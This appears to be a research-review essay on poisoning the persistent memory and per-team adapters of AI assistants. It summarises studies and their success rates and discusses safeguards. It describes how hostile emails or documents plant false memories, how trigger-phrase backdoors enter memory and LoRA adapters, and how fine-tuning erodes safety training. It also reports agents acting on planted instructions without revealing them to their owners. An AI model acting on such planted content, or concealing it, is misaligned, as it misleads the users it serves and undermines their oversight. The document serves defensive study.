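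Assistants can also remember things from sources the user did not write. Where the feature is available, ChatGPT can personalize responses using a user's connected Gmail account. With the user's permission, Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use Gmail, Google Photos, and records of searches and YouTube viewing. Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text into their Gmail inbox by sending them an email.

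If Larkfen emails the user posing as Tarnsby Bank, it does not have to make the assistant save a memory, because the email is already somewhere the assistant may look. The attack could easily fail, since the spam filter might catch the email or the model might recognise it as a fraud. But deleting saved memories would not remove the email. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini might otherwise find the information in either place. If the user deletes only the email, Gemini's answers may not change until days later.

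An assistant can also import information about a user from another assistant. Google's *Make the switch* explains how users can ask their old assistant to summarize the information it has about them, then paste the summary into Gemini. Claude also has an experimental import feature. OpenClaw can copy memory files from several coding assistants, but it keeps them in separate folders and doesn't add them to MEMORY.md.

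These features save people from introducing themselves again, but they can carry over false memories along with true ones. A summary from ChatGPT might list Larkfen's number among the user's banking details, with no indication that it came from a stranger's web page. Because the user would paste in the summary, Gemini could reasonably treat it as the user's own information. Deleting the original note from ChatGPT would not remove the copy in Gemini.

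## How often planted memories work in controlled tests

The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini showed that a stranger's text can get into an assistant's memory, but not how often such attacks succeed. Researchers have since repeated them many times under controlled conditions and found success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted as success.

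### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted memory has to get through three stages. The assistant writes it to memory, the software retrieves it for a later request, and the model acts on it. If $w$, $r$ and $u$ are the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the one before, the chance that the attack changes one later answer is

$$P_1 = w \, r \, u$$

Suppose an email has a 60% chance of making an assistant save a note with Larkfen's phone number. When the user later asks about Tarnsby Bank, the software loads the saved note half the time, and the model uses it in 40% of those cases. A saved note therefore changes 20% of relevant answers, so the attack has a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) of changing any given one.

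A user who asks about the bank ten times is at greater risk. If the answers are independent once the assistant has saved the note, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$P_{10} = w\left[1-(1-ru)^{10}\right] = 0.6 \times (1-0.8^{10}) \approx 54\%$$

Asking more questions cannot raise the risk above 60%, because in the other 40% of cases there is no note. If the ten questions are nearly identical, the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the risk could be as low as 12%. These rates are invented, but a paper about this attack could truthfully report 60%, 20%, 12% or 54%.

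### Attacking a memory that other people use

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on agents whose users all share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send requests and read the answers but cannot edit the memory directly. The agents save past requests with the reasoning used to answer them. When a new request arrives, they load the most similar saved ones as worked examples.

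The attack, called MINJA, makes an agent swap one thing for another. For example, a hospital agent might look up the wrong patient whenever staff ask about a particular one. The attacker asks ordinary questions about that patient and adds a plausible reason for using the other patient's record. The agent reasons its way to the swap and saves that reasoning as an example. The attacker gradually drops the added reason from later requests, so the memory fills with normal-looking questions and wrong reasoning.

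The team tried nine different swaps in each setting. Each attack used 10 or 15 hostile requests, mixed with 30 or 50 from ordinary users.

| Agent and what the attacker swapped | Model | Written | Later answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, medication | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
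| Online shopping, product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages were 98.2% and 76.8%. The last column combines retrieval and use, so it doesn't show at which of the two steps an attack failed.

The agents' design partly explains why so many planted records were saved. The hospital and exam agents saved every request they completed. The shopping agent saved only successful ones, but it relied on the user's feedback to identify them, and in these tests the user was the attacker. Hostile requests also made up nearly a quarter of the total. The false records had no correct ones to compete with, because none of the ordinary requests concerned the patient or product under attack.

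Dong and colleagues tested part of this themselves by raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100. The success rate of the patient attack fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while the medication and shopping attacks stayed above 80%. The team suggests the patient attack weakened because questions about patients are short and similar, which makes it harder for the software to retrieve the hostile records.

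In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) then added correct memories about the patient under attack. They tried 50 versions of the attack, using one pair of patients and one question about the length of a stay in intensive care. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six correct memories already in place, two of them about that patient, it worked about 6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on Llama.

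The attack seems to have failed at different stages in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the software usually loaded the correct records instead of the hostile ones. The Llama agent accepted nearly all the hostile records, but its answers followed the correct examples.

Doubling the number of hostile requests from two to four made little difference. The software looked for records worded like the new question, and honest questions about the patient were closer matches than hostile ones that also mentioned someone else. When the software loaded ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Those ten were probably the whole memory, which held six correct records and four hostile ones.

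Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. Their experiment is too small to establish that, and their software compared spelling, while most of Dong and colleagues' tests compared meaning. As with the spam filter, the number of correct records about the same patient probably matters more than the total number of records. A hospital may have hundreds of saved questions about a long-stay patient but none about someone admitted that morning.

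MINJA also relies on the agent saving its reasoning nearly word for word, but many memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on three such systems, each already holding 2,000 harmless memories, and the attack changed only 1% to 26% of the answers. The systems often dropped parts of the false reasoning or split it into separate notes.

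Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, which succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on the same systems. It plants a backdoor in the memory, a false claim that the software is meant to retrieve only when a request contains a trigger phrase. The attacker puts the trigger and the claim in one statement so that the software is less likely to separate them, and makes the trigger resemble a name because rewriting usually leaves names unchanged. These success rates count only requests that contain the trigger. The attacker still has to get that phrase into someone's request, perhaps by putting it in a document that the person will ask about.

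### False memories from documents

An outsider can usually reach a user's private memory only through something the user asks the assistant to read. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this with news articles, legal filings, computer code and other documents. The attacker could add text to a document but knew nothing about the user's existing memories or later conversations. In 700 tests, the attacker added text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. In 500 of these, the memory was meant to change what the assistant said, for instance by recording a brand preference the user didn't have. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did, such as where it uploaded files.

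The researchers measured each stage separately. They first counted how often each model saved the false memory. Then they placed a sample of 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. The table shows the results when the model itself selected what to save and the later request was related to the false memory. The last two columns include only cases where the memory was in the model's context.

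| Model | Written, speech | Written, actions | Acted on, speech | Acted on, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

A separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the false one 90% to 98% of the time when the request was related to that memory, but only 3% to 18% of the time when it was unrelated. Even when the false memory was loaded for an unrelated request, it usually didn't affect the response. A false memory that the user likes a certain brand of drink will therefore seldom affect the answer to a question about tax.

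The paper's best-known result is that false memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of tests. That range comes from the last column of the table, so it excludes attacks that failed earlier. A conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections, which would wrongly include memories the software never retrieved.

The difference is largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted on 60% of the false memories about actions that researchers gave it directly but saved only 6.5% of such memories itself. Multiplying its rates for the three stages gives an overall success rate of about 4%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall success rates for related later requests of 41.0% to 73.9% for speech and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% for speech and 5% for actions.

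These rates also depend on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to save, it saved fewer false memories. For GPT-5.5, the rate for speech fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the team imitated the way Claude or Gemini presents documents and memory. Claude still resisted false memories about actions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests its training helped.

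The strength of the attack matters just as much. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model improve the attack while another criticised it. With an older method, which put the false memory in a fake user review, GPT-5.4 saved only 3.0% of the false memories about speech, while DeepSeek V4 Pro saved 79.0%. The team also took 25 attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried them on each of three live assistants, where 22 to 24 planted the memory.

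In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a single message to plant one false record about a broad topic, such as health. MemoryOS, a memory system, retrieved the record for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. When the record was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of the questions overall. On another system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. Retrieval on MemoryOS fell from about 61% for the first question on the topic to about 35% over the first fifty, as newer conversations accumulated.

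Tian and colleagues also tried three simpler kinds of hostile instruction. The software retrieved these into the context fairly often too, but the model never gave the attacker's answer. The successful kind required access to the model's weights, and an instruction prepared for the 7-billion-weight model had no effect on the 3-billion or 14-billion version.

### A single email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker send one email, with no information about how the agent reacted. They counted an attack as a full success only if the agent's reply did not reveal it to the owner.

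Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases in areas such as health, money and cybersecurity. A real mail server delivers the hostile email among harmless ones. The agent reads its inbox when its owner asks for a summary or when it runs a scheduled check. The team then makes an ordinary request in a new session to see whether the false memory changes the agent's behaviour. They trained a language model called MemGhost to write the hostile emails, using 52 of the cases and an imitation agent as the target, and tested it on the other 56.

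| Model | Why the agent read the email | Written | Reply revealed nothing | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Schedule | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Owner's request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Schedule | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Owner's request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Schedule | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% or more | 78.6% |
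| MiniMax-M2.5 | Owner's request | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every false memory, but when its owner was waiting for a reply, it often wrote out its reasoning, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks will be harder to notice in agents trained to work without describing each step.

No real owners took part in the experiment. Another language model judged whether each reply mentioned the change, so the test measured only whether an owner could have noticed it. Some people would overlook one odd sentence in a long summary of their inbox. Others might open the memory file and find the false entry, although the researchers assumed that owners don't routinely check it.

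MemGhost's training favoured emails that got a false memory into one of the files that OpenClaw, the study's main agent, loads in every session, so retrieval was less of a barrier. But the attack also succeeded 85.7% of the time in scheduled runs when OpenClaw used a searchable database instead.

The selection of cases raises the figures for the last stage. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4. They kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. This is reasonable for a benchmark about getting memories into an agent, but it removes many attacks that would have failed at the last stage. If the attack never worked on the 92 discarded cases, GPT-5.4's success rate would fall from 87.5% of the 108 to about 47% of the original 200.

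The rates also come from skilled attacks. A plain request to silently save the memory never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it worked 78.6% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast in scheduled runs. Dash and colleagues tried six kinds of attack on OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes, and report that they succeeded about 50% of the time on average. They count an attack as successful if it gets the false content into memory, so their figure is not comparable with the last column of the table. They also found that agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

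### Storing an instruction without acting on it

An agent may save a hostile instruction and do nothing with it for weeks. The model may have recognised the instruction as suspicious, or no one may have asked for anything it applies to. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, distinguished between these explanations by testing 29 models and model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

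In the first session, the agent had to look up a company's compliance rules and save any it found. The documents included a false rule that copies of outgoing emails must go to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review the saved policies and draft an email about a project. The tools were simulated, so no email left the system.

This set-up makes the attack easy because the user asks the agent to save rules and two of the three available documents are hostile. The results are therefore useful for comparing how often the agent saves planted rules with how often it acts on them, but less so for estimating how often such an attack would work in an office.

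Seven of the 29 models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven others sent it less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. But these three rarely sent any emails, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news about the project. Leong then gave them the missing content and asked them to send the email.

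| Model | Address stored, draft test | Sent to attacker, draft test | Sent to attacker, when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 had no failures in the first test but failed every time in the second. Leong changed both the content and the request, so it is unclear which change mattered, but the zero failure rates in the first test were poor evidence of resistance.

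Counting stored addresses can also overstate how often the attack works. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. In the second test of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the memory held a plain instruction to forward emails in 17 runs, and the model emailed the attacker in 11 of them. In the other 23 runs, the memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address, and the model never emailed the attacker.

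Mistakes in the test can also make models look safe. In an earlier version of the study, a software bug discarded the false rule when the agent tried to save it. GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. An even earlier screening of 21 models found no failures in 210 runs because the agent was searching an empty document collection.

### Why shared memory is more like Tay

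Like the people who set out to corrupt Tay, the attacker in MINJA is a user who only needs to talk to the system to make it give other users bad answers. When each user has a private memory, an attacker has to get text to each victim's assistant through an email or a web page, and the false memory normally affects only that victim.

Sharing a memory also multiplies the effect of one successful attack. In the invented Larkfen example, a note has a 60% chance of being saved and, once saved, makes 20% of the relevant answers wrong. One owner who asks ten relevant questions would get an average of 1.2 wrong answers. If 200 employees share the memory and each asks ten, the average total is 240. There is a 40% chance that the note isn't saved and no answers change, but if it is saved, about 400 answers will be wrong. To get the same average from private memories, an attacker would have to target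 200 assistants separately.

Organisations have good reasons to accept this risk. Sunil and colleagues explain that questions from one doctor or nurse can help a records agent answer others. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Tag, a team agent for the workplace chat service Slack. It serves everyone in a channel and builds a shared context, so a message from one member, or from someone who has taken over their account, could influence its answers to the rest.

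Ordinary ChatGPT accounts don't share memory in this way. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of users sharing their saved memories, but that setting concerns training and doesn't load one person's notes into another's conversation. MINJA's results therefore apply mainly to agents that serve a team or an organisation. Dash and colleagues leave shared memory out of their study because including it would mean assuming a more powerful attacker.

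A shared memory, like Cleverbot's store of replies, is easier to repair than a model's weights, and an administrator may be able to see which employee's request created a false record. The users are also colleagues with named accounts, whereas anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay. Their honest questions can protect the memory, as the correct records did in Sunil and colleagues' experiment. This protection is weakest for a new patient or an obscure supplier, because nobody has asked about them yet.

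## Model weights tuned to one user or one team

A provider can train an adapter on a team's work so that the team can share knowledge through the assistant without keeping a shared file of notes. The assistant then answers from adjusted weights instead of rereading the same documents. This suits lessons that matter to only one firm, like CodeBot's hundred corrections.

### How a small adapter changes a large model

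The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from an AI company, explains that LoRA leaves each of the model's tables of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. In practice, developers also multiply $BA$ by a constant that sets the adapter's strength.

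When the model processes an input $x$, the adapted table gives

$$W'x = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{8} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ is the matching column of $B$. Each $a_i$ measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input, and $b_i$ adds a change to the output in proportion. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the shared one.

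The formula also shows how one provider can serve many versions of a model. The server calculates $Wx$ for all its users together, as it would without adapters, and then adds each team's small correction to the results for that team's requests. The adapters also take little storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a rank-8 adapter on every table has about 24 million numbers and takes up about 48 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 16 gigabytes for the whole model. Adapters for a thousand teams would need about 48 gigabytes, instead of the 16,000 needed for a thousand full copies.

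Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Even a rank-1 adapter was enough when the model learned mathematics from rewards, because each reward carries so little information. An adapter's small size therefore does little to stop it from learning harmful behavior.

### What companies offer and what they plan

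Microsoft already tunes models for some individual organizations. Its guide for administrators describes Copilot Tuning, which required at least 5,000 Copilot licences during its preview. An employee selects files from the company's document store, and Microsoft copies them and trains a model on the copy for a task such as summarizing or writing documents. Later edits to the files don't affect the model until the company retrains it. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft then paused tuning in one of its tools while moving it to another, with a preview from September 2026 and general availability planned from December. Cursor also plans organization-specific models.

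Engram, a startup launched in June 2026, aims for much more frequent learning. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, co-founder Jessy Lin said that Engram trains a model for each team on the team's documents, conversations with agents and feedback, using several kinds of adapter. This requires access to a model's weights, so it is easiest with open models. Chief executive Dan Biderman said that facts should enter the weights "at least with some cadence", which suggests periodic updates rather than one after every message. The method will be fast batch retraining if Engram tests each update before a team uses it, and closer to online learning if it doesn't.

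Most of this work is still in development. AI Engineer's *Engram*, a company profile from August 2026, lists an interface for agents as the company's first product. It describes the work with the note-taking service Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as under development, and the work with Microsoft 365 as a pilot. Engram (2026) claimed in its launch statement that its models match or outperform frontier models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. In the same statement, Notion's co-founder said that in tests the models approached frontier quality with about ten times fewer tokens.

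Researchers have also trained weights directly on one person's reactions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned three writing preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. The preferences were compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user changed their mind or two colleagues wanted opposite things.

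### Cartridges: studying documents in advance

Engram builds partly on Cartridges, a method that Engram's chief technology officer, Sabri Eyuboglu, developed at Stanford. Cartridges is meant to reduce the memory a model needs to keep long documents in its context. As a model reads, it calculates numbers for every token and stores them in the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the text for each new word. A version of Llama with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory for a context of 128,000 tokens.

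Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced this store with a much smaller one that they trained in advance. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers in the small cache, $Z$. At first they trained $Z$ to predict the documents' text, and the model learned to recite them perfectly but answered other questions badly. They then had the model write conversations in which it quizzed itself about the documents, and trained $Z$ on those conversations so that

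$$f(\theta, [Z, q]) \approx f(\theta, [d, q])$$

where $d$ stands for the documents and $q$ for a question. In other words, the model with the small cache should give nearly the same probabilities for each next token as it would with the full documents in its context.

On collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of answers from the full documents while using 38.6 times less memory, and they let a server produce 26.4 times as much text per second. They also did better than a LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose, and the software could load two Cartridges together without retraining either.

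The software loads a Cartridge where the documents would have gone and can leave it out of the next request, as it can with context. But a Cartridge consists of trained numbers, like an adapter, so nobody can search it for a phone number. If one of the documents falsely gave Larkfen Helpdesk as Tarnsby Bank's support line, the model might generate several questions and answers about that line, turning one false sentence into several training examples. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured memory, speed and accuracy but not resistance to hostile documents, so how often this would happen is unknown.

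### What separate adapters protect

If each customer has its own adapter, poisoned data from one customer should not affect another. Customer $j$ uses the weights $\theta + \Delta_j$, where $\theta$ is the shared model and $\Delta_j$ is that customer's adapter. A false support line trained into a law firm's adapter therefore doesn't affect the answers a hospital gets. This is an advantage over training everyone's conversations into $\theta$, provided that the software always loads the right adapter and the provider doesn't also train the shared model on customers' data.

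Separation does not help if the shared model is already compromised. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that behaved normally until a customer fine-tuned them, which activated a hidden tendency to mention a fast-food brand. On three of the four datasets the researchers used for this fine-tuning, the models mentioned the brand often, in up to about half of responses. The fourth dataset, a set of general instructions, weakened the tendency. These were small models, but a base model like this could affect every customer who tuned it, and a customer who checked it only before tuning would find nothing wrong.

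Future products could also deliberately weaken the separation. Biderman told Sequoia Capital that he would like people to be able to take some of the skills they had taught a model to their next job, after removing anything that belonged to their old employer. A false habit could carry over with the useful skills, even after confidential information was removed.

### One colleague's examples

Everyone on a team uses the same adapter, so one employee's conversations, or a supplier's document saved in the shared workspace, can change the answers everyone else gets. A team's dataset is also small, so an attacker may not have to add much to it to change those answers.

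In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how little poisoned data a backdoor needs in a simple case. The adapter turned a model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter that labelled messages as prompt injections or harmless. Lelle trained it on 546 ordinary examples plus injections that began with a reference to a particular internet standard and were labelled "harmless". The attack succeeded if the filter let through an injection that began with that reference.

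| Poisoned examples | Rank of the adapter | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 31% |
| 20 | 16 | 73% |
| 25 | 16 | 100% |
| 25 | 8 | 53% |

With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the data, the rank-16 filter still classified about 95% of ordinary messages correctly, the same as without poison. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, was easier to attack, and five poisoned examples made the attack succeed 58% of the time. A lower rank gave some protection on the small model, but more poisoned examples might have overcome it.

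Lelle considered a stranger who publishes a poisoned adapter for others to download. Such an attacker controls the whole training process, though this attack only required adding examples. An employee could easily contribute 25 examples in a week, but would usually have less control over them than Lelle, who wrote both the message and its label. A provider such as Engram decides how to turn a team's documents and chats into training examples. An assistant that writes open-ended answers may also be harder to corrupt than a filter that chooses between two labels.

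Lelle cites a study of federated fine-tuning that may be closer to a team's situation. Its participants were honest, but each had some poisoned data, less than 10% of the total. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences that look for malicious participants failed to stop it. Something similar could happen if Larkfen emailed the same false notice to a whole department.

A team could test the finished adapter for backdoors, but it would have to guess roughly what the trigger was. Lelle's filter responded to any reference to the same series of internet standards, but not reliably to similar references from other organizations. A test that tried many opening phrases separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without false alarms. Another test, which examined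 only the adapter's weights, was perfect on the smaller model but not much better than guessing on the larger one, where random differences between training runs obscured the differences caused by poisoning.

The more recent *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a defence that tries to repair a poisoned adapter after training, also tests adapters from third parties. Neither study measures what colleagues receive when one employee contributes hostile material to an adapter trained on the team's ordinary work, which is the experiment a buyer of such a product would most want to see.

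### Losing safety training without an attacker

A team's adapter could also become less safe without anyone trying to corrupt it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion weights complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, sentence classification or code. Adding harmful examples made this worse. The researchers treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, and test methods for preserving old skills as a remedy.

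Very little training can be enough to undermine a model's safety guardrails. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied models that briefly adjust their weights before answering each question and then reset them. In one test, the model trained only on the harmful request itself, with no disguise or sample answer. In another, it first trained on five hostile examples. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, using the number of LoRA updates that had the greatest effect.

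| Model | No update | Trained on the request | Trained on hostile examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% |

Across all the models, training on the plain request raised the average from 4% to 17%, while training on hostile examples raised it to 95%. The larger models resisted training on the plain request well, but not training on hostile examples. The effect of the plain request was also erratic. Qwen3 8B's rate was 16% after one update but 2% after five. The experiment shows that safety training can fail after a handful of updates. It doesn't show what months of ordinary work would do to an adapter, because the models reset after each answer.

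In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a personal adapter that learns as its owner talks. Their software trained the adapter on each user message after it was sent and kept the adapter until the end of the session. They gave four small open models 100 series of increasingly harmful questions, once with these updates and once with fixed weights. The updates raised the share of final requests that succeeded by 13 percentage points on average, or by 22 points if the attacker had ten tries. On the two most resistant models, the rate for ten tries rose from 20% to 51% and from 19% to 43%.

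The conversation itself could explain part of this, since the models' earlier answers also differed. To check, Feng and colleagues tested one model's adapter on the final request with no conversation before it. The ten-try success rate was 35%, compared with 5% without the adapter, so the weights caused some of the effect. The effect was narrow, though. On harmful requests about other subjects, the success rate for a single answer was 2.1% with the adapter and 1% without it.

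In this experiment, the attacker and the user were the same person, and the adapter was discarded when the session ended. Feng and colleagues did not test what would happen if a provider kept such an adapter and shared it with a team, but other members might then be exposed to the weakness, most likely when they asked about the same subject.

Saved notes can weaken safety too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that assistants with harmless memories about their users complied with most kinds of harmful request more often than assistants with no memory. The effect was largest in systems that retrieved detailed records of past conversations and smallest in those that kept more abstract notes. So a loss of safety alone is not a reason to prefer notes to adapters.

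### Screening messages one at a time

A company using Copilot Tuning can check all the files it selects before training starts. But an adapter that keeps learning receives its data piece by piece, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this will make hostile examples harder to catch.

Biderman's approach to filtering makes this concern more pressing. He told Sequoia Capital that Engram tries to use "as few heuristics as possible" in deciding what to train on, because people see plenty of rubbish and still learn sensibly. But a model has no obvious way to detect that a well-written notice is false. Biderman was talking about data quality rather than attacks, and Engram may well screen for hostile text separately.

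The evidence from Feng and colleagues partly contradicts the argument. A filter that examined each message alone flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh of eleven messages. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't show how many honest sessions the filter would interrupt. Monitoring the weights worked much worse. Antonelli and colleagues had designed a detector that checks whether harmful answers have become more likely overall. On one model, it flagged none of the 100 attacks, although 73 had succeeded, because the attacks had changed the adapter mainly on one subject.

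The filter worked because the attack needed openly harmful messages. When Feng and colleagues tried two other attacks that kept harmful content out of the training messages, the updates gave the attacker no consistent advantage. When they trained the adapter on harmless or unrelated text, most of the advantage disappeared. The messages that weaken a model's refusals may therefore be fairly easy to recognise. Such a filter would not catch Larkfen's false phone number, because a message containing it doesn't look harmful.

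### Finding and deleting a lesson

Written memories are much easier to inspect. Harvey shows its users a card whenever its assistant saves something, and lets them search, edit or delete each memory.

Removing something a tuned model has learned usually means replacing the whole adapter. In Copilot Tuning, an administrator can block an agent immediately or delete it along with its model and the copied files. Deleting a false document from the company's own document store doesn't change the copy or the model, so someone also has to retrain the model. Restricting who can tune models doesn't revert existing ones.

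Removing one lesson is harder still if the adapter has kept learning since. Suppose the provider updates it every night:

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + u_t(\Delta_{t-1})$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the adapter after night $t$, and $u_t$ is that night's change, which depends on the previous night's adapter. If the false number entered on night 10 and someone noticed on night 100, the provider could not repair the adapter just by subtracting $u_{10}$, because the next 90 updates were calculated from an adapter that contained the error and would have been different without it. A reliable repair would start from the night 9 checkpoint and repeat the later training on clean data, which is possible only if the provider has kept both the checkpoint and the data.

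The later data may not be clean either, because the next round of training may include summaries, emails and plans written by the team's agents. If an agent puts Larkfen's number in ten documents before anyone notices, deleting the original notice would leave ten copies for the adapter to learn from again. Saved notes carry a similar risk, but an administrator can at least search all the text for the number.

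However, written lessons are also easier for agents to copy to one another. A LoRA adapter is a small file too, but it works only with the model it was trained for, while almost any model can read a paragraph of English. A harmful instruction can therefore spread further as text, even between assistants from different companies. Even so, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes memories that many agents share and nobody can read as the greater concern. This seems right for a team that wants to find a false phone number, since one text search can find both the original and its copies.

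Companies may be able to use both. According to AI Engineer's profile, Engram's research with Harvey combines knowledge in the weights with structured notes and document search. Biderman thinks it is still unclear which knowledge belongs where, and compares the choice to writing down a hotel room number but memorizing the password to one's home. Support line numbers would be safer in the notes, where corrections take effect immediately. But if the adapter has also learned Larkfen's number, the assistant may still give it after an administrator has deleted every note and document that contained it.

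## Safeguards for stored memory

An administrator can delete a false note within seconds of finding it, but the assistant may already have used it for weeks. Safeguards can act earlier: when the assistant writes the note, while it is stored, when the software retrieves it, or when the model acts on it. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards that act when the assistant writes the note, although a false note often looks harmless until someone relies on it.

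### Before the assistant saves a note

An assistant can ask its user before saving anything. This works best if the software shows the exact text and its source, and saves nothing until the user clicks a button. A "yes" typed into the chat is a much weaker safeguard. Dash and colleagues tested hostile text that told an agent to save a memory once its user gave a common positive reply. The text planted the memory in 67.9% of attempts on OpenClaw and 76.0% on Hermes. The same trick made Gemini remember a belief in a flat earth.

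Confirmation also takes up the user's attention. Someone who has approved forty harmless notes may approve the next one without reading it. Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real people would approve a false note.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the owner's request that told the agent to report what it had checked and done. In the table, a full success means the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal it and later acted on it.

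| Agent and model | Memory saved, normal request | Memory saved, with report | Full success, normal request | Full success, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The extra sentence made the attack much easier to notice, but the false memory often stayed in storage, so the owner still had to read the reply and delete the memory. The test didn't cover scheduled runs, when the owner may not see a reply.

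A stricter rule disables the memory tool whenever the context contains text from a web page, document or email, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The block has to last until that text has left the context, and Gemini's restriction of this kind seems to have ended too early. The block also has to cover any background process that later summarises the chat. The drawback is that a user can't ask the assistant to read a contract and remember the renewal date.

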